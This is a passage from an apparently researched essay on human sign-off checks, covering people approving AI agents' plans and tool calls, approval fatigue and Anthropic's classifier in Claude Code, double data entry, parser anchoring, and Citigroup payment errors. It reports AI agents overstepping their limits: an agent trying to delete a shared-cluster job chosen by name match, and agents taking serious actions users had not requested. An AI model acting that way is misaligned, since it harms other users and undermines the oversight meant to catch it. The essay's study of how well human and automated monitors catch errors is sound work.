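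Badly chosen examples could even do harm. If many of Siu's participants stopped at the first winning plan, showing them another would only have encouraged them to approve. Siu and colleagues recommend displaying example plans beside the specification but did not test this. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates examples from temporal formulas and reports that it was useful for writing driving scenarios, based on the authors' own experience rather than a controlled test.

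A good example can also reveal that a request was unclear, though resolving the ambiguity takes someone who knows what the request meant. One request in Zhong's study was to count Kyle's friends, and some participants lost time wondering what to do if two students were called Kyle. They could only guess because they had not written the request, whereas the customer who wrote about the boxes for Leeds would know what they meant.

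## People approving the plans and actions of AI agents

A wrong database query usually gives someone a wrong answer, but an AI agent can act on that answer. An agent is a language model that operates other software through tools, which are functions for jobs such as sending an email, deleting a file or paying a bill. Many agents prompt a person for approval before they act, and this approval may be the last check before money leaves an account.

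### From a request to a payment

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, asked people to supervise an agent on simulated errands. In one, the user wants to know how much they owe on the credit card ending in 12345, repay it with $12,000 from a savings card, and see the bills due in the next 30 days. The agent first wrote a plan in English with a main step for each of these. It then turned each step into a tool call, a structured record that names a function and gives a value for each of its arguments (the details the function needs). The call for the payment was:

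`pay_credit_card(source_card=6212345678900011, target_card=12345, amount=12000)`

The call uses a real function, gives every argument a value, and has the right savings card and amount. But it identifies the credit card as "12345", when the function needed the full number, 4980981092312345, and the plan had no step for looking that up. An operator who compared the call with the request would find "12345" in both, even though the value is wrong, as with the date 5/6 in the paper order.

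A real bank would probably refuse this payment, which would at least alert the user. An agent can do more harm by filling a gap with a value that works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a case from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs running on a shared group of computers, picked the closest match by name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

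*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, gives a rough idea of how often arguments change between a proposed tool call and the actual one. In two parts of the test, models called a proposed tool 1,133 times. Software found a changed value in 59 calls, a changed target in 17 and a missing argument in six, or about 7% altogether. Another 357 calls only represented the same details differently, so an operator looking for any difference would mostly find harmless ones.

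### Plans that looked right

He and colleagues recruited 347 people through Prolific and analysed results from 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks and a few outliers. Each person had six errands for an AI agent to carry out. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could approve or change each call, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is much weaker than current models, so its error rates are out of date, though people's reactions to a fluent but faulty plan may have changed less.

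The table's trust figures combine the two groups that could not edit the plan. The last four columns show how often the errand ended correctly in each group.

| Errand | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan | No involvement | Plan editing | Call approval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Faulty | 84% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Faulty | 84% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
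| TV repair booking | Faulty | 94% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Weekday alarms | Correct | 95% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flights | Correct | 86% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 87% | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

People trusted the faulty plans exactly as often as the correct ones, about 87% of the time. This is slightly unfair to them, because the question was whether the plan could lead to a correct outcome, and the credit card plan did so in 78% of runs without any involvement. (That figure is hard to reconcile with the missing card number, which He and colleagues say prevented the agent from completing the errand correctly.)

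The currency plan put two trades into one main step. The system made only one call per step, so the agent never made the second trade. People could have caught this error because a tutorial had explained the format, but 84% still trusted the plan. One participant wrote of the plans in general, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

This experiment can't show whether higher stakes make people more careful, because the three errands with faulty plans (currency, credit card and repair) were also the three that people in a small pilot had rated the riskiest of the six.

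Letting people edit the plan raised the share of correct results for the currency trades from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But for the alarms, where the plan had already been right, the share fell from around 92% to 78% because some people made false corrections.

Approving each call made a clear difference only on the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. When people could intervene, correct results rose from 6% to 23%, so they corrected about 18% of the runs that would otherwise have failed. Across the six errands, full involvement raised correct results by an average of two percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance, and it made the work more demanding.

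Agents also made mistakes in function calls when the plan was good. He and colleagues examined 717 runs with a high-quality plan, of which 235 ended wrongly. In 49% of those failures, the agent chose the right function but gave it a wrong argument. So about one run in six went wrong in a way that nobody could have seen when approving the plan.

### Permission prompts in daily use

Most field data on supervision comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

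Those percentages cover only the prompts that people still saw. Of all users, 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

Experienced users turn approval prompts off more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions. According to Blockchain News's summary, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

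Growing trust is one explanation for the rise in automatic approval. Anthropic adds that some of the rise may come from people adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves (reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026). The data covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

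The rise in interruptions could mean that experienced users watch the agent closely instead of approving each action. It could also happen because users who turn prompts off have to intervene mainly by interrupting. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about why they step in. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Many interruptions are therefore probably meant to redirect the agent, and an interruption may be too late if the agent has already deleted a file.

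None of these usage figures includes the number of proposed actions that were wrong, so they cannot show how many errors people caught. The approval rate for paper orders has the same limitation.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and suggests that they scrutinise plans more. They may well, but a plan also contains more actions they could object to. If users had a 3% chance of objecting to each action, independently of the others, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 actions (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without looking at any action more carefully.

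Developers' own accounts suggest that many approval prompts get little attention. In Wu's survey, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues call this a habit rather than a mistake, since quickly approving a familiar, harmless command can be sensible.

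### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic also measured a catch rate directly, using a seeded error. It hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls the general problem "approval fatigue". It does not report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session, so some of the drop could come from people who rush and therefore see more prompts.

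Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught only six commands that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier, and the test probably favoured the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also chose clearly dangerous commands, which may be the kind its classifier recognises best. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and even if they had caught twice as many commands, they would still have approved almost three-quarters of them.

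### The plan, every action or only the risky ones

Each point of approval suits different errors.

| What the person approves | What they can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | A misunderstood request or a missing step | A wrong argument that the agent chooses later |
| Every action | A wrong argument before it takes effect | Errors that appear after their attention has faded |
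| Selected actions | Errors in actions that seem risky | Errors in actions that seem routine |
| The finished result | Errors that are visible at the end | Harm that nobody can undo |

Waiting until the end to check can also waste time, because one early mistake may spoil every later step. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes software that chooses when a person should check the agent's work during a task, to minimise the total time. In a test with 48 people, who also had to repair the agent's mistakes, this cut completion time by about 14% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% preferred it. These results don't show whether people caught more errors.

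Approving every action separately can also fail because several harmless-looking actions can add up to a harmful one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the full invoice rows.

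Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
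| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The summary of the consequence may have helped further, but after Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and scenarios, the gap between the last two rows could have been due to chance. The study was also small, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

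The fuller prompts took longer to review and led people to refuse more safe requests. If ten of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would stop about three more unsafe requests with the summary than with the short description. They would also refuse about 58 more safe ones and spend nearly five extra hours. That could be worthwhile for large bank transfers but far too disruptive each time an agent wants to open a file.

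An agent must therefore decide which actions to ask the user about. One approach is to consider what would happen if the action were wrong. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent search and read files freely. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review them with version control, which keeps a history of changes. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the classifier unless the user has already allowed them.

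Sorting actions by type misses errors that depend on the details. An order for 400 boxes of paper uses the same function as an order for 40, so the supplier would also need a rule about unusual quantities. That rule would not stop an agent from sending the right quantity to York instead of Leeds.

### Should agents ask less often?

The main argument for fewer prompts is that people have limited attention. Suppose that asking less often kept the catch rate at 17%, as it was early in the Anthropic testers' sessions, instead of letting it fall to 5%. With a rule that showed them only 30% of the dangerous actions, people would then catch about as many as if they were shown every action, since 30% of 17% is about 5%. But even with a rule that picked out every dangerous action, people would still approve 83% of them. Cutting prompts therefore does little for safety by itself, and the agent also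 needs a better prompt, an automatic check or a way to undo mistakes.

Anthropic offers some evidence from real use that an automatic check can work better than manual approval. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also don't account for how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

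The best argument for keeping a person involved is that the user knows what they meant. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its pipeline on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The pipeline let through 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Some of these actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so people do catch errors of this kind.

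In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. If asked, the user could clarify this in a few seconds. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

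In Wu's survey, developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of the agent's actions.

Warning people about the risks may not be enough to make them review agents' actions closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about such problems is unlikely to make people careless, but it evidently did not make these developers as careful as the others.

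Developers who inspected a line-by-line list of code changes did report reviewing several sensitive kinds of action more closely, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that the list gives people something concrete to check. A comparable prompt for the credit card payment would show the full number and name of the card about to receive the money. The missing number would appear as an obvious blank, which the user could fill in before the agent tried to pay.

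## Second checks in data entry and bank payments

Even a clear approval prompt only works if the operator reads it. Independent re-entry relies less on the operator's reading. A second person or system produces the record from the source without seeing the first version, and software lists the fields where the two differ. For more than twenty years, researchers who type up paper forms have been testing this method against reading over the finished record. Banks often use a different check, in which one employee enters a payment and others review and approve it.

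### Typing the record twice

Suppose two clerks at the paper supplier each enter the order from the email. If one types 400 boxes and the other types 40, the software shows a mismatch and somebody checks the email. It also shows a mismatch if one clerk swaps Leeds and York or forgets the delivery hour, mistakes that a clerk reading over a finished form could easily overlook. An error gets through only if both clerks make it, or if the person who settles the mismatch picks the wrong value.

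Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three ways of entering data from 30 paper sheets. One group typed everything once. Another typed everything once and then compared the entries with the paper by eye (visual checking). The third typed everything twice (double entry). The visual checkers made about 31 times as many errors as the double-entry group and did not do significantly better than the students who checked nothing.

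A few typing errors can badly distort the results from a small dataset. If 30 people all answer 4 on a seven-point scale, typing one answer as 44 raises the average to 5.3. In the experiment, 66% of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a statistic that shows how consistently a set of questions measures the same thing. Some values were wrong by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

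These results are hard to reconcile with those from Houston, where voters caught nearly 99% of the changes on their printed ballots. But the voters' only task was to find changes, while the students were checking their own typing on sheet after sheet and probably expected to find few errors.

Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, later tested people on errors they had not made themselves. They planted errors in the data from 20 sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct them. Double entry was again clearly more accurate than the other methods, which were visual checking, reading the data aloud with a partner and reading it aloud alone. People reading alone were often substantially more accurate than pairs, so adding a second person does not necessarily improve a check.

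### Who does the second entry

Professional data entry shows the same advantage, though a smaller one. Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003) used 560 forms from Japan's kidney transplant registry. Two operators typed the forms and made 358 known errors in 104,720 fields, or about one in every 290. The researchers then compared double entry with reading aloud, in which one operator reads out the typed data and another follows along on the original form. They tried each method with the operator who had typed the form and with a different one.

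| Second check | Errors caught by the same operator | Errors caught by a different operator |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 69.0% | 88.3% |
| Reading aloud | 39.9% | 59.5% |

With a different operator, double entry would miss about 42 of the 358 errors and reading aloud would miss about 145. The choice of operator mattered almost as much as the choice of method. Operators who retyped their own forms missed more than two and a half times as many errors as operators who retyped someone else's. A person who misreads a handwritten 1 as a 7 may well make the same mistake when retyping the form.

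Double entry also makes errors more common among the fields the operator has to check. Someone reading over the registry data has to find one wrong field among about 290. If the second typist makes as many errors as the first, the software would flag roughly 650 of the 104,720 fields, and the first entry would be wrong in about half of those. If people miss rare things mainly because they are rare, as the visual search experiments suggest, this should help the operator a great deal.

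### Errors that survive double entry

Someone still has to resolve the mismatches correctly. Whenever double-entry participants in Barchard and colleagues' experiment left an error in the data, they had made the two entries match each other, sometimes by adding a new error. They evidently saw the mismatch itself as the problem. Barchard and colleagues suggest telling people to make the entries match the original sheet, and perhaps having someone else resolve the mismatches.

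Double entry also leaves far more errors than simple probability would predict. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008 and found error rates of 0.29% of fields for single entry and 0.14% for double entry. If two typists made independent errors in 0.29% of fields, both would be wrong in about eight fields per million, and they would often type different wrong values, which a comparison would flag. The pooled rate for double entry is 1,400 fields per million.

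Some of the gap comes from comparing different studies. Garza and colleagues included studies that did not test both methods on the same forms, and they warn that different ways of counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more. That still leaves most of a factor of more than 150 unexplained. The rest probably comes from causes that affect both typists, such as bad handwriting, and from people settling mismatches wrongly.

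Typing is also the easier part of many jobs. When people had to pick the right values out of a medical record, the pooled error rate was 6.57%, about 23 times the rate for single entry. An email order is somewhere between the two, because the clerk has to decide that York is the billing address but does not have to search a long record to find it. I therefore expect two people working from emails to disagree more often than two people typing from forms, and to share more misunderstandings.

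### The time it takes

Double entry took Kawado's team 74.8 hours, 29% longer than the 57.9 hours for reading aloud. It was also slower in most other comparisons, though *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), a poster on the same four checking methods, cites one 2014 study that found it faster. The extra time would be a bigger problem for the paper supplier, because the parser is meant to save clerks from typing orders, and re-entering every order by hand would give up that saving.

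Reducing data entry errors does not always change a study's results much. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* examined four trials of albendazole, a drug for intestinal worms. (Kato-Katz is a method of counting worm eggs under a microscope.) Double entry reduced the number of errors but had little effect on the estimated number of infected people or on how the researchers classified the drug's efficacy.

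This fits with Barchard and Pace's alarming results if an error's effect depends on the size of the dataset. If 3,000 people answer 4 and one answer is mistyped as 44, the average rises only to 4.01. A few random errors may have little effect on a large trial's conclusions because those rest on totals and averages. A warehouse acts on each order separately, so an error in one order does the same harm however many others are right.

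### Correcting a parser's grammar

Linguists have tested what happens when people edit a machine's analysis instead of starting from the source. Researchers need sentences with known correct analyses to train and test parsers, the programs that analyse grammar. They often get these by having people correct a parser's output. As with dependent verification of occupation codes, there is a risk that the first answer will influence the second.

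Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured that influence in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. A parser identifies each word's part of speech, finds the word it depends on and labels the relationship between them. In "you need help", for example, "help" is a noun that depends on "need" as its object. One draft analysis in the paper labelled "help" a verb, and the reviewer had to correct both the part of speech and the relationship.

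Five trained MIT students annotated 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second reviewed it. A third reviewed the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth reviewed the output of another parser, RBG. This produced three reference analyses of every sentence. The researchers assigned roles at random, and reviewers did not know whether a person or a machine had written the analysis.

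Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against all three versions. The table shows the share of words that each parser gave both the right link and the right label.

| Parser | Scored against the human version | Scored against edited Turbo output | Scored against edited RBG output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| RBG | 82.1% | 84.9% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well when people had written the reference from scratch, but each scored about four points higher than the other when people had made the reference by editing its output. A company's current parser would have the same advantage over a rival if the company compared them against its approved records. GPT-4 similarly scored higher against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

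The two parsers, Turbo and RBG, each scored higher against the other's edited output than against the human version. They made some of the same choices, and reviewers left many of those in place.

Anchoring explains much of this. Reviewers who started with a parser's analysis stayed closer to it than people who started from scratch. If the human version were always right, the Turbo parser would have been wrong on 17.7% of words. Reviewers changed only 10.8% of the words in its output, so they could have fixed at most 61% of its errors. For RBG, the same calculation gives at most 68%. These figures are rough because the human version also contained mistakes, and reviewers may have been right to leave some words that differed from it unchanged.

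Berzak and colleagues had the fifth student choose the better version wherever there was a disagreement, without knowing where each analysis came from. For links between words, the judges preferred the human version to edited Turbo output 64% of the time and to edited RBG output 61% of the time. So anchoring lowered the quality of the edited versions. But the judges preferred the edited Turbo version in more than a third of cases, so part of the parser's higher score was justified.

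Carelessness alone does not explain the anchoring, since the reviewers had trained for two months and then annotated and reviewed sentences for another five. The form also placed a hash sign beside each word, meant to stop reviewers from approving words without looking. They had to delete the sign to approve the analysis, or type a correction after it. No group worked without the sign, so we can't tell whether it reduced the anchoring, but it clearly did not remove it.

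An earlier study was more favourable to editing. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (2010), Karën Fort and Benoît Sagot compared labelling parts of speech from scratch with correcting a program's labels. Correcting improved quality, and even a fairly inaccurate program made the work faster, but its labels also biased the people correcting them. A 1993 study by Mitchell Marcus and colleagues also found that correcting a program's labels gave better results than labelling from scratch.

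The findings conflict less than they seem to. Berzak and colleagues had a second person review the work done from scratch, but Marcus's group did not. A person correcting a parser's output can do better than one person working alone from scratch and still do worse than two people working without the parser. Labelling parts of speech is also simpler than working out the structure of a sentence.

Both parsers are now outdated, and a better one would leave fewer errors to miss. But people would still tend to keep what is already there, and the remaining errors would be harder to notice if they looked more plausible.

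### Two parsers that disagree

The experiment also suggests a less laborious way to use re-entry. When a reviewer approved one parser's analysis but the other parser and the human version both contradicted it, the judges preferred the human version about 80% of the time. When both parsers had given the approved analysis, the judges preferred the human version only 52% to 58% of the time.

Berzak and colleagues therefore propose that people review the parts on which several parsers agree and analyse the rest from scratch. Turbo and RBG gave the same link and label for 87% of words, so people would analyse about 13% without a draft. The paper supplier could run two different parsers on each email and have a clerk enter any field on which they disagree, without seeing either answer. If the parsers disagreed about the quantity, the clerk would read the email and type 40.

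The experiment didn't test this arrangement. Its weakness is that the parsers can agree on a wrong answer. If both read 5/6 as 6 May when it meant 5 June, the clerk would see 6 May with no flag.

### Extracting data for systematic reviews

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they write systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and combine their findings. They record details from each study, such as the number of patients and the size of the effect. Often two people do this work, and either both record the data separately or one records it and the other checks it.

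Some teams now have a language model do the first extraction. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (2025), Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues tried this in six ongoing reviews, with a person verifying the model's output. This method was about as accurate as extraction by people alone and took less time. Like the Vienna radar trial, the study is a useful comparison with manual work, but it does not show how many of the software's errors people caught.

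A model can also check data that a person has extracted. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol*. They used a person's entries for ten documents from a review of health objectives in urban and regional planning. They gave the model the spreadsheet of entries, the review's instructions and the documents, five at a time.

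The model described the original extraction as accurate and suggested 53 minor changes, 12 of which the researchers thought might add something. They then put 39 deliberate errors into the spreadsheet and prompted the model to compare it carefully with the documents. Some errors were wrong dates or random sentences. Others came from swapping the contents of columns, which could list a policy's weaknesses as its strengths, or swapping rows, which put one document's findings under another's name.

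The model found two of the 39 errors. With so few errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, which is still very low. Swapped entries are especially hard to catch because the words do appear in the sources, like Leeds and York in the email. The model had approved the good spreadsheet and then largely approved the bad one, so its approval was almost no evidence that the data were right. If a clerk catches 70% of errors and a second reader catches 5% of the rest, 28.5% still get through.

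Stewart-Evans and colleagues deliberately kept their approach simple to see what a researcher without special skill in writing prompts might get. The job was difficult because the model had to check several documents and many columns at once, and many of the entries were passages of text instead of single values. The team recommends testing other models and methods.

They also had the model extract the data. For simple details such as authors and dates, its accuracy was 83% with one method and 100% with another. For open-ended findings, it produced 26 relevant passages with the first method and 47 with the second, while the person had found 206. Software comparing the model's version with the person's would flag nearly everything, so independent re-entry works only for fields where two careful people would write the same thing.

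### Do newer models catch more?

Newer models do better at some kinds of checking, though the evidence comes from other tasks. GPT-5.5 caught about nine in ten of the faulty mathematical statements in its largest test, and Anthropic's classifier blocked a similar share of dangerous commands. Both models judged one statement or action at a time, which is easier than searching a spreadsheet for entries in the wrong row. These results make the 5% from 2024 a poor guide to current models, but they don't show that a current model would find the swapped entries.

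Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large (from 2024 and early 2025), as reviewers of conference papers. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers, each error contradicting something else in the same paper. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to verify the claims.

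The two models also had different weaknesses. Working from text alone with the ordinary request, Pixtral caught 36% of contradictory numbers and Qwen caught 1%. For invalid statistical claims, the rates were 67% and 28%. Pixtral had also proposed the planted errors and judged whether the reviews had found them, which may have favoured it. But neither model caught any case in which Alharbi had reversed the direction of a trend, so using both would have been no better than using one for those errors.

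### When two checkers miss the same errors

How much a second checker adds depends on how many of the first checker's misses they catch. Suppose two people each catch 70% of errors. If their misses are independent, 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 30% get past both, the same as with one checker.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If each person misses a share *m* of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

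*m*² + *r·m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the result for independent checkers, and the second is the penalty for missing the same things.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both people miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 30% |

A miss rate of 30% is not unusually high. Garza and colleagues cite studies from other fields that found error rates of 16% to 30% in human inspection.

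Checkers who never speak to each other can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. In the emissions experiment, people caught about 82% of altered digits but only 31% of values that broke a rule. If a batch had equal numbers of both, one checker would miss 43.5% of the errors on average. A manager who assumed independence would expect two checkers to miss 19%, but they would miss about 25% overall, including 3% of the altered digits and 48% of the rule-breaking values. A third checker would bring the total down to about 17%, and almost all of the remaining errors would break a rule.

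The errors that reach a second checker are ones that someone has already missed. This is one reason successive checks can have diminishing returns, as when doctors removed only about half of the significant dictation errors that transcriptionists had left.

Two people can also make the same mistakes because they were shown the same draft. In Marcus's 1993 study, people agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech labels when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected the same program's output. Some of the extra agreement probably came from correcting real mistakes, but some may have come from leaving the same mistakes uncorrected. Two signatures are therefore weaker evidence that a record is correct when both people started from the same draft.

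People may also put less effort into a check when they know that somebody else will do it too. Having a partner did not help the students in Skitka's flight simulation. If two checkers rely on each other, each will catch less than the 70% measured when someone works alone.

### Three people and the Revlon payment

Two expensive mistakes at Citigroup show how this can happen in a bank. In both, employees or contractors typed the details into forms and other people approved the entries. Neither involved a parser, so the cases are evidence about second approvals but don't show how often people miss a machine's errors.

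In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the entire loan about three years early. In a 2021 ruling, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan described how the mistake happened.

To pay the interest, the staff had to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the loan, and then divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank. Diverting the principal required entries in three fields, "principal", "front" and "fund". A contractor filled in only the first. A second contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three people believed this was enough, although the bank's instructions required all three fields.

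The contractors could see the form, but it looked right to anyone who misunderstood the rule. The manager had a message that the principal was set to go to the wash account, which was what everyone intended. The software displayed a standard warning that money would leave the bank, but it did not include the amount. The warning would also have been true of a correct payment, since the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

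If two approvers each caught 70% of errors independently, 9% would get through. In this case, the approvers shared the belief that had caused the error, so their approvals were far from independent. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. Even double entry might have failed, because another contractor could have filled in only the same field, and the two entries would have matched.

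A check that did not depend on the three fields would have been much more likely to catch the error. Someone could have worked out the interest due, about $7.8 million, and compared it with the total the software was about to send, without knowing what "front" and "fund" meant.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned his decision in 2022.

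### An $81 trillion credit

The second mistake needed no specialist knowledge to spot. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to a February 2025 *Financial Times* report. The payments had become stuck in the bank's system, so an employee entered them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't.

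A second employee assigned to check the entry also missed the error. It is unclear how the amount appeared on their screen. A long row of digits without commas is easy to misread, and someone who knew that the payment was for $280 might have looked only for those digits. But the correct amount was simple, and $81 trillion was more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets. Software with a basic upper limit could have rejected it.

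The two failures call for different remedies. The Revlon approvers needed either to understand the form better or to have a check that didn't require them to. Independent re-entry is better suited to the $81 trillion error. If a second employee had typed the amount from the original payment instruction, the two entries would have differed unless that employee also left the zeros in place, which is quite possible on such an unfamiliar screen. A separate, blank field for the second entry would have avoided that problem.

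Approvers may well have stopped many other wrong payments that never made the news, so these cases cannot show how often they catch errors. The *Financial Times* also reported that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before, but these counts are as hard to interpret as near misses at a pharmacy.

A third employee discovered the $81 trillion error about 90 minutes after Citigroup posted it, by noticing a problem with the bank's account balances. Detecting the error this way did not depend on anyone reading the original form correctly. The bank reversed the error several hours later, and no money left Citigroup.

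## How to design and test a sign-off step

Two people approved the Revlon payment, and Citibank still sent nearly $900 million by mistake. A law that requires human review can fail in the same way if it doesn't also require evidence that the reviewers catch errors.

### What European law requires

The most prominent legal duty of this kind, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's online edition, *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article explicitly names.

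A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because two people who rely on each other may miss the same errors. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

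The law firm Cuatrecasas' briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* divides high-risk AI into stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Software that fills in orders for paper would normally fall outside both groups.

As of October 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

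Even when it does, it will not set a minimum catch rate. A supplier could explain automation bias in a manual and claim to have made people aware of it. Similar teaching helped Skitka's students with only one of the two kinds of error. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty is difficult to enforce. A supplier has little control over context, such as whether a clerk approves orders between phone calls.

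### Can oversight make things worse?

The policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people seem unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who signs off on each decision, without fixing the algorithm. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

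His concern is still current. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the safeguard US policymakers now choose by default when they regulate government AI.

The doctors who checked AI-drafted replies and Anthropic's testers missed most of the errors, which supports Green. But voters in Houston who had a list and knew what to look for caught nearly all of the errors, which suggests that people can do this work in some conditions.

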